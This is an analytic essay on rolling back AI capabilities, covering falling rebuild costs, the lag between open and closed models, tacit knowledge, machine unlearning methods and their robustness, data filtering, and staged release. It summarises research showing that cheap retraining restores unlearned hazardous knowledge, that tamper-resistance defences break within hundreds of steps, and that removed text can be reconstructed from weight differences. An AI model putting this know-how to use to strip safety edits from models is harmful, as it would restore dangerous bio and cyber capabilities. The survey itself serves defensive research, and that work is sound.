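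For rollback, the access effect is the main problem. A model that can break into an unpatched hospital network remains dangerous even when better models exist. The performance effect helps if defenders use the better models to find and fix the flaws first. Pilz and his co-authors think this could work in cybersecurity but warn that attackers may keep the advantage in biotechnology. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest developer has hardly any lead left on that task.

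The access effect gives a simple formula for the delay. Suppose that rebuilding a capability costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C/g^t. An actor with a budget of B (a budget here, not the earlier cost in the formula for the share of a gain undone) can afford it once C/g^t has fallen to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

years. With C at $100 million, the waiting times in years are:

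| Budget | g = 6 | g = 3 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $10 million | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| $1 million | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| $10,000 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 10.1 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the cost, so even a large increase in cost adds only a modest delay. If a developer keeps its recipe secret and false starts triple what outsiders have to spend, the added delay is ln(3)/ln(g) years, whatever the outsider's budget. That is about 0.6 years at g = 6 and exactly a year at g = 3.

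Secrecy works better if it slows the rate at which outsiders' costs fall. If developers stop publishing new methods and those costs fall threefold a year instead of sixfold, an actor with $1 million waits 1.6 years longer and one with $10,000 waits over three years longer. But the whole industry would have to keep its methods secret for years, and DeepSeek chose to publish R1's.

The formula has serious limits:

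- The sixfold estimate counts calculations, not dollars. Pilz and his co-authors report that AI chips have doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. If that continues, g is about 8.5 and the actor with $1 million waits 2.2 years instead of 2.6.
- It covers only the final training run. Salaries, data and failed experiments can cost more than the run itself, and they may not get cheaper at the same rate.
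- g is an average. Costs can drop suddenly when somebody publishes a method like R1's.
- A developer that starts from released weights or distils a rival's model has a much lower C from the first day.
- The uncertainty in g carries over. At g = 50 the actor with $1 million waits 1.2 years, and at g = 1 it waits for ever.

The fall in the computing needed to build a model also undermines plans to limit the spread of AI by monitoring large computing centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, discusses one such plan, Plan A, under which developers could safely publish new methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to use them. backslashN argues that if leading models need under 10^26 calculations, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, or may be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" models, so Fable and Mythos could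 well have taken more. That may postpone the problem, but if the computing needed falls sixfold each year, a model that now needs five times the limit will fall below it within 11 months.

### The lag between closed and open models

Most people never have to rebuild a capability themselves, because they wait until a developer with a large budget does the work and publishes the weights. With costs falling sixfold a year, a developer that has half of C to spend can afford the task in under five months.

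The measured lag is close to that. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on a version of the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. For each leading open-weight model, it measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. Since January 2026 the average lag has been four months, or 8 points on the scale, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months, so the gap has widened slightly.

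Lags are longer on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cyber skills, as reported earlier, and about 7 months for interpreting photographs of furniture assembly. *Beyond the binary* cites an older Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, from 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used about 110 results from 17 tests. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the nine tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, and a model distilled from a rival may do better on familiar kinds of problem than on new ones. The private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar task. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

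A short lag doesn't mean that open models will soon match the best current model. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a broad index of ability, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to match it.

All of these figures count from a closed model's public release, although the company has usually had the model for some time by then. Anthropic's August model had gone unreleased for more than three months when Kaplan published his chart. The diffusion lag is longer than any of the published estimates if it is counted from a capability's first appearance inside a laboratory. That extra time is useful only if somebody outside the laboratory knows about the capability and can prepare for it.

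### Results that outlast the model

A model's discoveries can spread without anyone rebuilding the model. HAWK, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Experts had reviewed it for two years without breaking it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

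Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting 128 bits to 64 would reduce that work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is still enormous but no longer out of the question for a rich government.

Like an exploit, the attack works without the model that found it, because it is mathematics that any competent cryptographer can follow. Deleting Mythos Preview would not have made this attack harder to use, though it would have made the next such attack harder to find, at least for people without a comparable model.

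The permanence was welcome in this case because nobody had deployed HAWK, and a flaw is best found before anyone depends on the scheme. If banks and governments had been using it, they would have needed months or years to replace it, and withdrawing the model would not have given them more time.

### Could the skill be lost?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues, against the usual view, that a technology can be uninvented even if its workings are public. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they learn by practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Tacit knowledge is lost if the last people who have it die without training successors, even though libraries can preserve explicit knowledge indefinitely. If everybody stopped designing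 nuclear weapons for about two generations, a later government would still have the documents, but it would have to reinvent much of what the designers had known.

Their case rests partly on how badly the physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated the work. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943. Robert Oppenheimer had thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems, and the physicist Eugene Wigner thought the rest would be easy once there was enough plutonium. But the Los Alamos laboratory grew to about 3,000 technical staff in under three years. In 1944 the laboratory had to abandon its plutonium gun design because plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had tested. The replacement needed blocks of explosive with no cracks or bubbles, and the laboratory made more than 20,000 castings while learning how to produce them.

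The Soviet programme still had to do this work even though it had stolen plans. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the bomb with a detailed diagram, and the programme began by trying to copy the American design. According to the article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), the Soviet and British efforts still looked more like reinvention than copying. The weapon designers interviewed for the article also stressed the judgment they had built up through nuclear tests. When the US stopped testing for three years from 1958, staff came to trust their computer models more, until a later test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons.

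MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to take the argument too far. People who know that a bomb is possible will try harder to build one. Some of the necessary skills survive in other work, such as nuclear power and conventional explosives. And a crude bomb may need much less skill than the elaborate ones governments have built.

Some of the skill in AI development is tacit too. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper in 2020, and two years later Meta published OPT-175B, an attempt to match it. Training took about two months, and engineers had to restart it by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. When he asked authors for help, he succeeded with about 85% of the papers whose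 authors replied and 4% of those whose authors didn't. Researchers may be more willing to answer questions about sound papers, but a gap that large suggests many papers omit something a reader needs.

People also take this skill to new companies. Tom Brown, who co-wrote the AlexNet study at OpenAI and helped lead the work on GPT-3, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in spring 2023, and by September it had released a small model that beat a Meta model nearly twice its size on the tests Mistral reported. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies would be unlikely to offer that much for knowledge they could get from a paper, though they also pay for talent and to weaken a rival.

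DeepSeek is the best evidence that a lab can match a model without hiring the people who built it. It matched o1, and Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers had studied and worked only in China.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails mainly because AI developers can practice far more easily. Few people have ever designed a bomb, and they could learn from full tests only when a government allowed one. Anyone who rents a chip can train a small model overnight and see whether a change helped. AI developers also record far more of what they do, because their work consists of code. Meta published the engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, so other teams could read how they had dealt with each failure. Where AI models can now debug a training run themselves, people can copy part of the skill by copying the weights.

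Uninventing a capability would also require everyone to stop practising the skills behind it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes lasting disarmament as unmaking a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. When a company withdraws a model, its engineers and its competitors' engineers keep working on new ones. Even a strict worldwide ban on training large models would leave millions of people practising on smaller ones.

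A lack of tacit knowledge still slows newcomers down. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this effect to friction, which might delay an attempt to rebuild a nuclear arsenal long enough for others to notice. A new AI team without experienced staff wastes computing on mistakes a veteran would avoid. If these mistakes triple the cost of rebuilding a capability, and that cost falls sixfold a year, the team loses about seven months.

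## Unlearning: removing a capability from a model's weights

A developer may want to remove one capability without giving up the whole model. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can also write ordinary programs, which is all most customers want it to do. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or skill and keeps everything else. Current methods are fairly good at stopping a model from showing the unwanted knowledge but much worse at removing it from the weights, so anyone who has the weights can usually restore it with a little further training.

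### Exact and approximate unlearning

Interest in unlearning grew partly out of privacy law. The EU's data protection regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company may already have trained a model on it.

In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model from scratch without the chosen data, so the new model can't have memorized any of it. But this costs as much as the first training run. At the prices assumed earlier, that would be about $140 million for a model that took 10^26 calculations to train.

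In approximate unlearning, the developer edits the trained model so that it behaves as the retrained one would. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, write the goal as

p_u = argmin D(p, p*)

Here p* is the set of probabilities that the retrained model would give to every possible answer, and D measures how far another set, p, is from p*. The developer looks for the edited model, p_u, that comes closest to p*. Nobody can calculate D for a large model, because finding p* would require retraining it. Developers therefore work with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep.

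For a privacy request, the forget set is the documents the person wants erased. The forget set for a dangerous capability is much harder to define, since nobody can list every web page that helped a model learn to find software flaws. The developer has to collect examples of the capability and hope they cover it.

The formula compares only answers, and two models can give the same answers with very different weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stricter definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that the training data said so. A method that truly removes this fact should produce the same weights in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

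I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about Y by studying those weights.

### How RMU works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, is still one of the most common baselines in unlearning research. It acts on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates for each token and passes to the next layer. RMU is designed to make these activations useless when the text concerns a forbidden subject, so that later layers can't use them to produce an answer.

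The developer first chooses a layer and a fixed random direction, u. It then runs text from the forget set through the model and adjusts the weights so that the activations at that layer move towards a multiple of u. It also runs text from the retain set and adjusts the weights to keep those activations where they were in the original model. Training reduces both errors together:

L = E_forget Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

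In this loss, h(t) is the current activation for token t, h₀(t) is the activation in the original model, c sets how far along the random direction the target lies, and E is the average over the texts in each set. The weight α sets how strongly the developer protects the model's other capabilities.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a token in a virology text has the activation (3, 1) and the random target is (6, −4). The squared distance is 9 + 25 = 34. If training moves the activation to (5, −3), the distance falls to 2, and the later layers receive something close to noise. If the activation for a token in a recipe drifts from (2, 2) to (2, 3), the second term adds α to the loss, and training pulls the activation back toward (2, 2).

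Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression: the model may still encode the knowledge but no longer shows it. Other methods aim to remove the knowledge, chiefly gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forget set less and less likely. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model's other capabilities, so most versions add a retain set. However, Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their inventors intended, and they cite growing evidence that many of the removal methods also only suppress knowledge.

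### What the WMDP test measures

The same researchers published RMU with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions cover fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Experts wrote them to test knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself, so that researchers can share the test publicly. Each biology question has four options, so random guessing should give a score of about 25%. Successful unlearning brings a model's score close to that level without changing its results on general tests, usually MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to physics.

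WMDP scores, whether high or low, are weaker evidence than they look. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They made a harder version by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also point out that the test covers factual knowledge. Carrying out an attack would take other abilities that multiple-choice questions don't measure.

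### Questions, prompts and further training

The simplest way to test unlearning is to ask the model about what it was supposed to forget. A stricter test uses indirect prompts, which reword the question, add hints or ask for a yes or no. The strictest test, which researchers call relearning, is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns.

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied all of these to 13 unlearning methods in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They used a small open-weight model from Alibaba that answers questions about pictures, and tried to make it forget the faces of three celebrities while still recognising seven others.

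Some methods stopped the model from naming the three people but not from confirming who they were. After a method called RAZOR, the model failed to name them in 94% of cases, but it still said yes 93% of the time when asked whether a picture showed a particular one of them. Several methods stopped the model from recognizing the three people only by ruining its ability to recognize the other seven. A method called HFRU, which changes only the part of the model that processes images, did best. After HFRU, the model almost never named or confirmed the three people, even with a hint about their careers, and it still named the others 99% of the time.

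The ranking changed when Lin and colleagues retrained the models on pictures of the forgotten people. Retraining on 1% of the pictures (about a dozen) undid more than 80% of the forgetting produced by a method called SLUG. Mmunlearner was the most durable method, and its forgetting was undone only when the retraining used at least half of the pictures. HFRU, which had been nearly perfect against prompts, was less durable than Mmunlearner. A developer that tested the methods only with prompts would have chosen the wrong one for a model it meant to publish.

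The test an unlearning method must pass depends on who has the weights. Users of a hosted model can usually only send prompts, so a method that withstands prompts may be good enough. If the host also lets customers train their own version of the model, the method must withstand training too. Someone with a copy of the weights can train it in private as often as they like. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing a model's output may be enough for harmful knowledge, while privacy law may require real removal. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but once other people have the weights, real removal matters more for harmful knowledge than for private data, because those people can undo the suppression.

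### How much comes back

In a relearning test, a model that answers correctly after being retrained on the forgotten facts may simply have learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the model unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any correct answers therefore had to come from information still in the weights.

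They did this mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using 628 questions for retraining and 157 for the test. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent with a retain set. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. The retraining went through the 628 questions at most six times.

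Every method failed to remove knowledge that the model had picked up in its original training. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as well on the withheld questions as the original model did after the same retraining. This ratio of test scores differs a little from the share of lost knowledge that came back, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 70.4%, which is 88% of 80%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has 45.4 points of real knowledge against the original's 55, or about 83%.

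Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. They also made a model that hid the birthdays of some invented people while still giving those of others. Retraining quickly raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

Two of the methods, gradient ascent and training on wrong answers, did much better in one experiment, where the researchers taught the model invented birthdays in a short extra round of training and then used each method to remove them. After either method, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. Facts that a model has learned recently and briefly may be easier to remove than facts it saw many times in its original training. Many evaluations of unlearning teach the model something new and then remove it, so they probably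 overstate how well the methods work.

### Methods that resist longer

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why knowledge returns so easily. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which almost all text shares, and only slightly along thousands of others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the shared directions. Retraining on any related text pushes along those same directions, so it reverses the change even for facts that the retraining text doesn't mention. With some simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses:

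recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is how much activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps (each one adjustment of the weights) and c is a constant unrelated to the c in RMU. If c · σₖ² · T is 3 for a shared direction, retraining reverses about 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps would reverse only about 3%.

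Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method called MCU that makes its changes along the minor directions. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, alone and with other techniques. One of these, MLP Breaking, disrupts a different part of each layer from the one RMU targets. Another, CIR, removes the shared directions from every adjustment of the weights. These are the results on the cybersecurity part of WMDP:

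| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

RMU lowered the model's general ability by 12 points, and retraining reversed almost all of the forgetting. Combining RMU with CIR and MCU lowered general ability by less than half a point, and after retraining the model did only slightly better than guessing. Much of the improvement came from CIR, an older method. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU lowered the score after retraining by less than a point.

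This is real progress, but only against an opponent who has some of the forgotten material and wants the model to recall the rest. Someone with a good collection of text on the subject can teach the model the subject again. No change to the weights can rule that out, because a model that can still be trained can be trained on that text. Developers can only try to make the retraining slower and more expensive.

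Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent attackers from restoring a capability that has been removed from a model. In a common version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training. The developer trains a temporary copy of the model to regain the capability, measures how far the copy gets, and adjusts the real weights so that the next simulated attack makes less progress. The developer hopes that real attacks will then fail too.

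Developers of such defences often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but they fail much sooner when other researchers attack them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defence lasted only several hundred training steps under outside testing. One reason is that developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks, and outsiders can try others. Deeb and Roger broke a defence called RepNoise by trying a wide range of training settings. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

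Several hundred training steps are hardly an obstacle because, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, anyone who can run a hundred already has the chips, software and expertise to run thousands. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a capability is worth $100,000 to an attacker and unlearning adds $50 to the price of using it, the rollback does almost nothing to stop anyone who can train a model. It may still stop people who can't, at least until somebody retrains the model and shares the result.

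### Leaving the material out

A model cannot recall what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology with dangerous uses.

They filtered the training data in two stages. A simple program searched for terms typical of the unwanted subject and kept every document with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the collection. A small AI model then screened the rest for documents to exclude. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8% of the total. Even then, the models did as well on general tests as the one trained on unfiltered data.

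The filtered models were far harder to retrain. They showed substantial resistance throughout training on up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than ten times what the best edits to finished models had withstood. One such edit, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations much as RMU does. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company adapting the model for honest work could have removed the protection by accident. Training the filtered models on the same articles didn't increase their knowledge of the missing subject.

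The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Getting the training text may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, consider it unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back. It probably would for an individual, but a government weapons programme already has the documents and the experts.

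Filtering the training text, however carefully it is done, also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

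People disagree about how much the gap matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model adds little. But a novice may not know which paper to look for, or may not understand it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, but they know of no test of whether large models with the relevant knowledge also search better than those without it.

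Filtering doesn't always work, either. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to work out why. The successes so far involve whole fields of science. Filtering has done less well with narrow topics within a field, and with general tendencies such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

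The larger drawback for rollback is that a developer has to filter the data before training. Training each model in this study took about 2.3 × 10^22 calculations, by the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token, or about $30,000 of computing at the prices assumed earlier. A developer that discovers a problem in a finished frontier model would have to pay for the whole training run again, this time on filtered data, which is a form of exact unlearning.

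### Teaching a fresh student

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for an unlearning method between a quick edit and full retraining. They first showed that a model's outputs are a poor guide to what it has forgotten. They trained one small model on all four operations of arithmetic and another without multiplication and division, then trained the first to copy the second until their outputs were practically indistinguishable. When they then taught both models multiplication and division, the first learned much faster because its weights still held most of what it needed.

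They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned multiplication about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on it. Copying the outputs had given it the permitted skills but not the hidden one.

This suggests that a developer could edit its model with an ordinary unlearning technique and then distil the edited model into a fresh student. The edit only has to keep the forbidden ability out of the outputs. In several of the experiments, the students resisted relearning almost as well as models that had never seen the unwanted material. In arithmetic, a poor edit with RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forbidden operations, and that teacher's student resisted relearning less than students of better teachers did.

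Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model only partly and letting distillation repair it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_edited + α · β · N

Here θ_edited is the edited weights, N is random noise, β is the strength of the noise, and α is the degree of damage (unrelated to the α in RMU). The edited model is unchanged at α = 0, and nothing of it remains at α = β = 1. More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

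Those results come from models with about 100 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. On Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, the method made WMDP knowledge slower to return but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as Google's original training. That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a longer repair.

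| Approach | What the developer has to do | Resistance to further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU and similar edits | Train the finished model briefly | Mostly undone by a few passes over 628 questions |
| Tamper-resistant training | Simulate attacks during further training, often at some cost to general ability | Several hundred steps under outside testing |
| Edit, then distil into a damaged or fresh student | Spend 60–80% as much computing as full retraining, for the strongest version | Close to a model that never learned the material, in tests of 500 steps on small models |
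| Filter the training text | Train from scratch, plus less than 1% for filtering | Substantial up to 10,000 steps, but no protection if the prompt supplies the text |

A developer that is already distilling a smaller model to sell could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost. This is probably the cheapest durable way to keep the capability out of the smaller model, though the large model would still have it.

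### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

Nearly all of this evidence is about removing facts. The capabilities that led people to consider rollback are mostly skills, such as finding a flaw in a program and turning it into an attack, and there are several reasons to expect skills to be harder to remove than facts.

Finding software vulnerabilities depends largely on abilities that a model needs for other work. Claude Mythos Preview looked for them much as a programmer tracks down an ordinary bug. An unlearning method that damages these abilities also ruins the model as a programming assistant, but if the method spares them, the model keeps most of its ability to find vulnerabilities. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem even for data filtering, the strongest method available.

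Facts can be entangled too. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that removing what a model knows about one person or brand can damage its knowledge of an apparently unrelated one, because the model represents them in overlapping ways. They warn that someone could use legitimate deletion requests to harm a third party this way. If knowledge of single names overlaps this much, a broad skill is unlikely to be stored in a separate part of the weights.

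A model can also work out a missing skill from what it still knows. A model that has lost multiplication but can still add can find 6 × 7 by adding six sevens. Similarly, a model that understands how a program manages memory has most of what it needs to see how the program might mismanage it. An isolated fact is different, since nobody can deduce from general knowledge that the WHO was founded in 1948. Researchers have found that language models can piece together general knowledge from scattered hints in their training text, so a filter that removes every explicit explanation of a skill may still leave enough for a model to infer it.

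A user can also supply part of the skill in the prompt. A security textbook, a description of a known type of flaw or a few worked examples may be enough for a model that programs well. The filtered biology models could use an abstract they had never seen when it was in the prompt, so a model that programs well should be able to use a security manual at least as effectively.

Testing is harder as well. Deeb and Roger's method depends on facts where knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another, and they acknowledge that it can't cover an ability such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Lee and colleagues did remove a skill, but they had generated the arithmetic problems themselves, so they could separate multiplication from addition cleanly. Nobody can separate the world's programs by skill that cleanly. The best result on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, 31.6% after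 retraining, therefore means that the model could no longer answer most of the questions, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the model could still find a flaw in OpenBSD.

### Only the copy that the developer edits

Unlearning changes only the copy of the weights it is applied to. A developer that has published a model or had it stolen can produce a cleaned version but can't make anyone use it. People who want the removed ability will keep the old file or find another copy. For them, the task is no harder than before, so even a perfect unlearning method would undo none of the gain. Models that other developers have already distilled from the original also keep what they learned.

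Publishing a cleaned version of a model can even help people recover what was removed. *TRACE* (2026) reports that someone with the weights from before and after approximate unlearning can often reconstruct much of the removed text. Anyone can have both versions of a public model. A company that hosts its model without releasing the weights has to guard the earlier weights as carefully as the current ones. It may have good reasons to keep them. Anthropic, for example, has promised to preserve every model it has released.

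Unlearning is more useful when the developer holds the only copies of the model. A host can replace the running model with an edited one, and users can't retrain it or go back to the old version. The edit works as a partial access rollback, removing one use and leaving the rest, much as Fable 5's new classifier did. It could complement a classifier, since a prompt that gets past the classifier would still reach a model that doesn't readily answer. As with a full switch-off, how much capability an attacker loses depends on what other models can do.

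A host can also make the edit easy to reverse. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) puts all the changes into an adapter and leaves the original weights alone. It removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest than most earlier methods, and the model stayed stable through four removal requests in a row. If an edit harmed honest users, the host could switch the adapter off. Anyone who downloaded the model with a separate adapter could do the same, so a developer that publishes weights would have to merge the adapter into them first.

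O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a model could filter sensitive material out of the model's training data and let only trusted users connect it to a database that contains that material. The model's ability to use text supplied in a prompt, which is a weakness in a public model, would then let vetted biologists work with the material. The company could revoke any user's access to the database at any time.

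It makes sense to use the more expensive methods on the next version of a model, because the developer is going to train it anyway. If the developer learns from the current model which knowledge people misuse, it can filter that knowledge out of the next model's training data for little extra money. The current model still has the knowledge, so this helps only if users switch. They usually do when the new model is better, but the people the developer is most worried about have a reason to keep using the old one.

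A developer that intends to publish a model should do all this before release. It can filter the training text, add defences to the finished weights, and then pay skilled people to try to restore the missing ability. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful uses before release. Such a test gives at best a minimum estimate of what outsiders will achieve, since they have more time and can use methods invented later. But it gives the developer a rough idea of how little an attacker might have to spend, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

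## Limiting copies in advance: staged access, encrypted weights and hardware locks

A developer that may want to withdraw a model later has to control from the start who can use and copy it. It can open access in stages, guard its own copies of the weights, and encrypt any copies that run on other people's machines. Researchers have also proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence. These measures are meant to stop copies from escaping or running at all, whereas data filtering and tamper-resistant training limit what an escaped copy can do.

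### Opening access in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives more users access in steps and checks for problems before each one. A cautious developer starts with its own testers, adds a few vetted partners and then many more, opens the model to the public through a hosted service, and only then considers publishing the weights.

The developer learns something different at each stage. Its testers find out what the model can do on tasks they thought of, and partners try it on real systems. Once the service is public, thousands of people try to get past the safeguards, and the developer can see how in its records. But ordinary users can't retrain a hosted model, so the developer learns little from even a year of public use about what people could do with a downloaded copy. It has to test that separately before releasing the weights.

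OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI staff watched online forums and found some people discussing misuse, but nobody who seemed able to carry it out, and that the discussion had declined by mid-May. Outside partners studied how easily the model's text fooled readers and how terrorists might use it. OpenAI admitted that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals nearly as well, so the forums were weak evidence about them.

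OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so it could have stopped at any stage but could not have withdrawn a model it had already published. Outsiders also shortened the delay. A student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released a similar model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its largest version. A leak can also cut a delay short. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

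Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview to itself and let more organisations use the model over time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Anthropic had also learned that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now took longer than finding them, which it could hardly have measured without outside partners.

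In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards, some of which Amazon's researchers got past within days. Anthropic had gone from about 200 approved organisations to anyone with a paid account so quickly that it had almost no time to learn from the larger group of partners.

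Since October, security workers have applied for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's models:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
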